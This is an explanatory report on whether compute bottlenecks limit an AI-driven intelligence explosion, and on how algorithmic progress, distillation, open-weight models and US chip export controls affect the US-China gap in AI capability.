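| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Even a speedup capped at 5.7 times would allow almost six years of progress in one year. But that pace would not last, because new ideas get harder to find, and progress slows again once research effort stops growing.

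### Epoch AI's case and Davidson's replies

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a software-driven acceleration could last only until compute ran short. Tom Davidson quotes and answers their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The researchers knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they looked at other industries. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Epoch thought a bottleneck of that strength would end the acceleration before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson could not tell exactly how they got that figure, so the ceiling of about six is his reconstruction.

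He thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The studies he has in mind typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

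Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms gradually adapt their methods to the inputs they have plenty of. A manufacturer might need decades to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, not compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so software progress increases both inputs to research. A sceptic might answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of compute for ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress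 did not slow. This is good evidence that progress does not need a constant supply of such experiments. But total compute and the number of researchers grew enormously over that decade, so the record does not show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Davidson relies most on two other arguments. The first is that the ceilings are implausibly low. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software, and he finds it hard to believe that this would not make progress at least ten times as fast. The second is that developers can improve AI in many ways, and an explosion needs only one that does not depend on large experiments. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Both arguments rest on judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could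 still believe in a low ceiling.

He puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. To meet the definition, effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) must rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

Davidson may understate how early a bottleneck would matter. He says the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 is small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but in the table, progress at ρ = −0.2 is already only a third as fast as at ρ = 0 when labour has grown 1,000-fold. His choice of a = 0.5 also favours an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, a would be about two thirds, and the ceiling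 would fall from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2 and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Their method relies on prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a firm that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will not. If firms keep their costs as low as possible, the elasticity of substitution σ is the slope in this equation:

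ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

This gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour replace each other easily, so compute would not cap progress.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, which they measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the firm can also run more experiments.

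The two estimates conflict because raw compute became cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, the firms spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Spending a larger share on something as it gets cheaper suggests that a firm is using it to replace other things, while doing so as it gets more expensive suggests that the firm cannot do without it.

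The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs they want to study. An error in the ratio's value would do no harm if the true ratio were constant. In the version of their model that uses near-frontier experiments, training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which makes a close fit almost automatic. Their staff numbers include people outside research, and they filled in many missing wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

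In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion unless each advance makes the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could have caused an explosion, which they consider implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-authored a year later, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. It notes that nobody knows whether researchers need more compute for experiments as the largest models grow. It also discusses evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at large scale, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas only work in very large training runs, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would soon exhaust the improvements it could use. But developers may have found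 such ideas because they expected to keep building larger clusters. If they could get no new chips, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Laboratories could test directly whether compute limits research progress by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of research labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. Their cheapest proposal is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

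Such a survey probably couldn't distinguish ρ = −0.4 from ρ = 0. With a = 0.5, doubling labour alone makes progress 38% faster at ρ = −0.4 and 41% faster at ρ = 0, a difference too small for any manager to judge. A hundredfold increase in labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 10 times as fast at ρ = 0. Only AI labour is cheap enough to supply in such quantities, so the experiment with AI researchers is much more informative than the survey.

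Cunningham and colleagues describe the closest thing so far to such an experiment, a test in which METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Each 1% improvement made by people cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but found hardly any more after spending a few thousand dollars. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a harder test by Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, even though the agents had thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments.

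The agents in both tests had compute for experiments and still did much worse than people, so the quality of their ideas seems to be what limits them now, at least on these tasks. This is weak evidence about ρ for human-level AI researchers, who would have better ideas and might run out of compute to test them. METR's curve for the agents also comes from a single run.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

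Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop without having to know ρ. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Each is an elasticity, so it compares percentage changes, and progress accelerates by itself if their product is greater than 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the first quantity at 1. The third is about 6.5 on their scale, so progress accelerates by itself only if the second is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must increase research effort by about 15%. For scale, Anthropic's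 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated. Research also needs compute, so total research effort would have grown less than staff productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. If compute for experiments became a bottleneck, the second quantity in this calculation would fall, because better AI would add less and less to research effort.

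Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, gets a result closer to the threshold with a later model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He argues that AI must improve quickly in two ways. It must take over more research tasks, or the tasks still done by people will slow the research. It must also do more work per chip, or the same amount of AI labour from a fixed stock of chips will be spread over more and more tasks. He measures each by the number of doublings that follow from one doubling of cumulative research effort, and both must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for work per chip (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

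Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run the AI researchers but leaves out the compute that experiments and training need. He gets his estimate of 1.07 by dividing the yearly growth in efficiency, 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, by the growth in laboratory staff, 0.86. But compute for experiments was growing too. If compute has a weight of two thirds and grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's stock of AI chips, total research input grew by 1.08 on the same scale and the estimate falls to about 0.85. The original estimate is so close to 1 that whether the condition holds depends on how compute is treated.

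### What the laboratories report about themselves

Most figures on automated AI research come from the companies doing it, and outsiders cannot fully check them. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these figures. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its staff in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

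None of these measures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. More code does not necessarily mean better models, and OpenAI's figure describes an input to research rather than a result. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that the laboratories do not systematically report how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments. That figure would be the most useful one for estimating how much compute limits this research.

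The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI, which researchers used mostly as an assistant. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models.

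The staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls in October 2026, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If research effort had in fact doubled, the feedback would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

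METR saw no major shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but said it had changed its mind several times and was not confident. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up might help other developers go faster.

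A doubling of the pace does not show whether compute is a bottleneck. Even at ρ = −1, the lowest value in the table, extra labour could make progress almost twice as fast. Anthropic was also adding chips during the period, including those it agreed to rent at Colossus 1, so it did not make this progress with a fixed amount of compute. A speed-up of five or ten times without extra compute for experiments would be much stronger evidence against a low limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress.

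### What each answer would mean for large and small holders

Suppose one developer has ten units of compute for experiments and ten units of research labour, and a rival has one unit of compute. With a = 0.5, the rival needs 100 units of labour to match the larger developer's pace at ρ = 0, and about 800 at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.4, no amount of labour is enough, because the rival's pace cannot exceed 5.7 and the larger developer's pace is 10.

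AI systems that do research also run on chips. If the rival also has a tenth as many chips for running them, each of its chips must do 100 times as much research work as each of the larger developer's to keep pace at ρ = 0, and about 800 times as much at ρ = −0.2. A developer with fewer chips therefore needs a very large lead in algorithms to overtake a larger one, even if thought can replace most experiments.

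A low ceiling would give the larger holder of chips a fairly stable advantage. If ten times the research effort eventually produces algorithms ten times as efficient, as Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 implies, a tenfold lead in chips would become a hundredfold lead in effective compute. That lead would then stop growing unless the lead in chips grew. A smaller holder could reduce it by getting more chips or copying the leader's methods. A chip shortage would slow the smaller holder's research as well as limit the number of AI workers it could run.

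Without a ceiling, timing would matter more. At the recent rate of about threefold a year, a 100-fold gain in efficiency takes about four years. If AI systems doing the research made progress ten times as fast, it would take five months. A small developer that started such an acceleration five months before a larger rival could make up for having a tenth of the chips. But the larger developer would be more likely to start first, as with reaching human-level AI.

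If ρ is around −0.2, as Davidson thinks possible, progress could accelerate at first, making an early start valuable, and then compute would increasingly limit everyone. A small holder of compute that had gained the lead would have to use that lead to get more chips before the limit slowed it down, perhaps by selling its AI's services or renting clusters from others.

All of this assumes that each developer keeps its discoveries to itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers that share improvements, and finds that progress across the whole field can become self-accelerating even if no single developer could achieve this alone. A developer with little compute would then benefit from experiments it could not run itself, and the research advantage of a developer with more compute would depend on how long it could keep its methods secret.

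## How quickly a lead in compute is eroded

Developers rarely keep their methods secret for long, and a rival with fewer chips can catch up by using better algorithms, open-weight models or distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's. None of these gives the rival more chips, but each shortens the time during which only the leader has a capability.

### Turning a ratio of chips into a lag

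Suppose that the leader reaches some capability today by using all its training compute, and that a follower has k times less. If better methods cut the compute needed for that capability by a factor g each year, then after t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of gᵗ. The follower can meet it once gᵗ equals k. With fixed budgets, therefore:

lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

For a 16-fold lead, the lag is about 30 months if g is 3, 19 months if g is 6, and 8 months if g is 60.

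In practice budgets grow. If the follower's training compute grows by a factor b each year, the lag falls to ln k ÷ ln(g × b). The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the difference is considerable. The table gives the lag in months for a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute:

| g | Follower's compute is fixed | It triples each year | It grows fivefold each year |
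|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| 16 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 60 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Faster growth in the leader's compute lengthens the time the follower needs to match later models, but not the time it needs to match today's best. Suppose g is 3, the leader starts with 16 times the follower's compute, and each year the follower's compute triples while the leader's grows fivefold. The follower then needs 15 months to match today's best model. After a year, the leader has about 27 times the follower's compute, and the follower needs 18 months to match the best model of that date.

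Most published figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, because that needs no forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will take to get where the leader is now. In the example above, the backward-looking gap is 12 months and the forward-looking gap is 15. The usual figures therefore understate how long a follower will take to catch up if its compute is growing more slowly than the leader's.

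The lag also depends on the logarithm of k, so it rises slowly as a lead in chips grows. If g is 3 and budgets grow fivefold, doubling the lead adds only three months, and multiplying it by ten adds about ten months. Scott Alexander's estimate that a tenfold lead is worth one to two years is somewhat higher. By contrast, the number of AI workers an actor can run rises in proportion to its chips.

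### How fast the compute requirement falls

Published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60, mainly because they measure different things.

Most of the low estimates leave out post-training. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling price of using open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

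In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI related each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to its training compute:

score = s × log(training compute) + quality of the algorithms

They estimated s from families of related models and treated the improvement that compute did not explain as algorithmic progress. The estimate of s is the weak point, because it rests on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. They also left out distilled models, which benefit from compute spent on another model. In an appendix, they tried a more direct method, comparing the compute used to train models that reached the same score at different dates. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but they considered this method less reliable.

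*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applies the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median level gives a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year and a weighted average gives about 60-fold, though single levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year, which is within this range.

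Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised several objections in the comments. Developers of newer models are more likely to have trained them for the tests. Reasoning models also get part of their score from using more compute when they run, which the method ignores. And because the method uses the model with the lowest compute at each level, one underestimate can set the whole trend. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 60. But one of the critics predicted that the compute needed to reach a given level would fall 13-fold in the year to September 2026. The author predicted a 20-fold fall, and both forecasts are far above threefold.

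MIRI's figure describes catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to reach a known capability falls. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, meaning how fast new methods improve the best models, because followers already know that a capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). The catch-up rate is the right one for the lag formula. It already includes the effect of distillation, so subtracting more months for distillation would count that effect twice.

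Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may explain more of this fall than new algorithms do. That would help followers, because they can buy data. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments, and the sellers often offer the same material to others months later for far less.

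### Who gains when methods improve

Falling training costs help both developers with a lead in compute and those behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where a given budget buys better performance. Training a model to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms together cut the cost nearly fourfold a year. By 2021 a student could afford to train such a model, while a company that still spent $1,000 could train a better one.

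They write a model's performance p as a function of i, the money spent on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. If everyone has the same two functions, whoever spends the most always has the best model and gets each new capability first, and everyone else gets it later.

Pilz and colleagues then relax the assumptions that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets new methods at once. Both changes favour large investors. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, an increase that few smaller developers could match. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this information for GPT-4.

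Followers benefit when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then the best one has had hardly any advantage over the rest. If a human-level system does some kinds of routine office work as well as anyone needs, a follower that reaches the same level will have caught up permanently in that work. Scientific research probably has no such ceiling within reach.

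Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. An improvement narrows the gap only if it helps these laboratories more than the leaders. A shortage of chips pushes a laboratory to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But testing ideas takes compute, and some methods save more in larger runs. Leading American laboratories also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. The Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models both came from companies with a great deal of compute.

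Copying published or leaked methods is faster than inventing them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. Even a follower that learned every detail on release day would need perhaps three months for its own training run. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they evidently still have to work out a lot themselves. Leaders also copy followers, most easily when the followers publish their models.

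### What distillation transfers

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. It has become more valuable as developers have shifted towards reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A follower can skip many of the failures by training on the leader's successful answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls this "adversarial distillation" when developers do it without permission and in order to build models for a foreign adversary.

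DeepSeek's experiments are the best public evidence of what distillation can achieve. The company trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Smaller student models learn less, however, and in one series of these experiments they learned much more of the teacher's mathematics than of its science. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 97% on one mathematics test and 72% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 93% and 49%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%.

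Epoch AI thinks distillation can improve compute efficiency several-fold across a broad range of work, though probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. The leader can also withhold its best models, and a follower will probably still have to do its own reinforcement learning to get a good reasoning model.

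Several writers think distillation has a smaller effect than the public debate suggests. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models are a very good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in written testimony that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to Chinese laboratories' published innovations. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation can help laboratories catch up considerably faster, but finds the likely impact of the campaigns Anthropic has described very mixed.

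### The United States and China

China is the main test of these arguments. According to Epoch AI, its best models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, and by 7 months on average. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* puts the gap at 6 to 8 months, and Hindustan Times reports estimates of 3 to 6.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to estimate how large the gap would be without distillation, using a method described by ChinaTalk. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on the historical relation between compute and capability, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Drawing on DeepSeek's experiments and other evidence, IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5 months, which is close to the measured gap.

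These numbers fit the lag formula, which gives 13 months for a 16-fold ratio if g × b is about 13. That would be the case if, for instance, the compute requirement fell threefold a year and training compute grew a little over fourfold. Because the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, halving the lag is equivalent to cutting the ratio from 16 to 4. This is presumably why 80,000 Hours likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Epoch's estimate of a "several-fold" gain is similar, but both estimates draw on DeepSeek's experiments, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

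The split between compute and distillation is less certain than the total. The figure of 16 counts all AI compute, including chips that serve customers. With the sevenfold ratio implied by Epoch's delivery data, the same method predicts a lag of nine months, so distillation would explain only the difference of about two months between that and the measured gap. The measured gap may also be too small. ChinaTalk adds two months to it because American laboratories often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. If the true gap is nine months and the compute advantage is worth 13, distillation accounts for the four-month difference. ChinaTalk nevertheless suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following the leader, because it also benefits from cheaper data, stolen secrets and methods that others have already tested.

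MIRI's catch-up rate also accounts for the measured gap. With g at 16 and the follower's compute growing fivefold a year, a 16-fold ratio gives a lag of about eight months, with no separate allowance for distillation. MIRI's rate already includes distillation, so this result is consistent with IFP's, but it doesn't show how much of the catching up is due to distillation. Hindustan Times reports Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's estimate. Khan has written for IFP on related questions, so the two estimates may not be independent.

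American developers are now trying to stop distillation, which is something like the missing experiment. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences, and Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Programming is especially hard to protect because a model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer has to reveal those actions, and a rival can train on them without seeing the reasoning behind them.

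If the defences hold and IFP is right, the gap should widen towards 13 months. That would take at least half a year, because even a follower that made no progress would fall only one month further behind each month. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months, partly because the United States has also made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips abroad. A wider gap would therefore not show which of the two restrictions had caused it.

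Heavy reliance on copying may also make it harder to overtake the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and thought distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance pull ahead.

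### Open-weight models

The lag formula no longer applies to anyone who downloads a model. A university with no training cluster gets the same model on the same day as a large company, and its lag behind the frontier is the time publishers take to release a comparable model.

That delay was also a matter of months in 2026, largely because most of China's leading laboratories publish their best models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This comparison covers only cyber tasks. Epoch has found a roughly constant lag in general ability, and it put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

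A leaderboard can make the gap look much smaller than a broader index does. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking of coding models within hours of its launch in 2026. But on the broader Artificial Analysis index, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Open models can erode a lead in compute only if some developer keeps publishing them. Epoch notes that companies often change their minds about this. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones, while Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. A developer with a human-level system would have stronger reasons to keep it closed, since each download would create a possible competitor to its own AI workers, and its government might forbid publication. The present lag between closed and open models is therefore a poor guide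 to how soon the public would get a human-level model. But Pilz and colleagues point out that publication is irreversible, so a single release by a developer or thief would be enough to make such a model public.

### Whether a lag of months would matter

A seven-month lag might be harmless, because companies and armies could take years to put human-level AI to full use, and a rival that got an equally good system seven months later would miss only a small part of that period. American models have led by about this much since 2023 without giving the United States lasting dominance. In Sytsma's simulations, a longer head start hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

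Even a slight lead is valuable in some contests. Pilz and colleagues cite trading, where a small advantage in speed captures most of the profit, and law, where the aim is to defeat the other side's argument. They also note that the owner of the first model to reach a new capability has a temporary monopoly on it. A state with the only system able to find a certain class of software flaws could use that time to break into its rivals' networks, or to fix the flaws in its own, which would protect it even after the monopoly ended. A temporary lead in biology would offer less protection, because a better model may not find a cure for a pathogen that a slightly weaker one later helps to design.

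The pace of progress matters even more. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a seven-month lead makes the leader's algorithms about 1.9 times as efficient as its rival's. If AI researchers made progress ten times as fast, the same lead would make them about 600 times as efficient, unless the leader's methods leaked or it ran short of compute for experiments. A lag that is harmless at today's pace could then be decisive.

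People who want to preserve the American lead often value it because it allows time to be careful. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead so that the United States has longer to manage the risks of automated AI research and more leverage in negotiations. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, argues that closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei adds that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

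ChinaTalk argues that this understates how much China's pace depends on America's. If American laboratories held back each new model for six months, Chinese laboratories would also have to wait six months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead more than such a delay, but less than they might seem to. IFP's figures imply that losing half its compute would set a laboratory back by only about three months.

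No one has established how long a lead would have to be to provide safety or dominance. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A useful answer would name a task, such as repairing critical software or testing a new model, and estimate how long it takes. Seven months might be enough for some software repairs, but rebuilding an economy around AI would take much longer.

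## Withholding chips from rivals

A leader that cannot keep its methods secret can still try to stop its rivals from getting chips. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022. It first restricted advanced chips and the machines that make them, and later added memory and rented computing power.

### How denial works along the supply chain

A few companies dominate each stage of making an AI chip. Nvidia designs the circuits with software mostly from American firms, TSMC makes the chips with ASML's lithography machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory. The United States can restrict foreign companies in this chain as well as its own, because American law requires a licence for some foreign goods made with American technology.

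Epoch AI has studied the effects on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, which can no longer legally have TSMC make its chips. Its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, lacks ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines. This is slower and more expensive, and it fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC. Defects ruin a larger share of big dies than of small ones, which is probably why Huawei shrank the two processor dies in its newest chip, the Ascend 950, from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each.

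Memory is currently the tighter limit. The first version of Huawei's Ascend 950 chip probably uses slower memory, with half the bandwidth of the previous model's memory, because Chinese factories could not make enough of the fast kind. Huawei designed that version for processing a user's request, which needs less memory traffic than generating the reply.

These restrictions take effect at different speeds. Within months, a ban on finished chips reduces how many a rival can install. A ban on memory has little effect until the rival has used up its stock. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the American ban of December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. A ban on lithography machines has the least effect at first, but it limits every factory the rival builds afterwards.

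### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those versions too, and a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the limits on chipmaking equipment.

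Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, and sold almost $18 billion worth to China before BIS began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. The United States lifted that requirement in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20.

BIS meanwhile extended its controls to earlier stages of the supply chain. Its December 2024 rule covered high-bandwidth memory, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains. In January 2025, after news that TSMC had made dies for Huawei, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out further checks for chip factories and packaging companies.

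In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau had previously refused such sales by default, but now judges each application separately if the chip's "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200, like the H100, scores about 15,800, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must also test samples.

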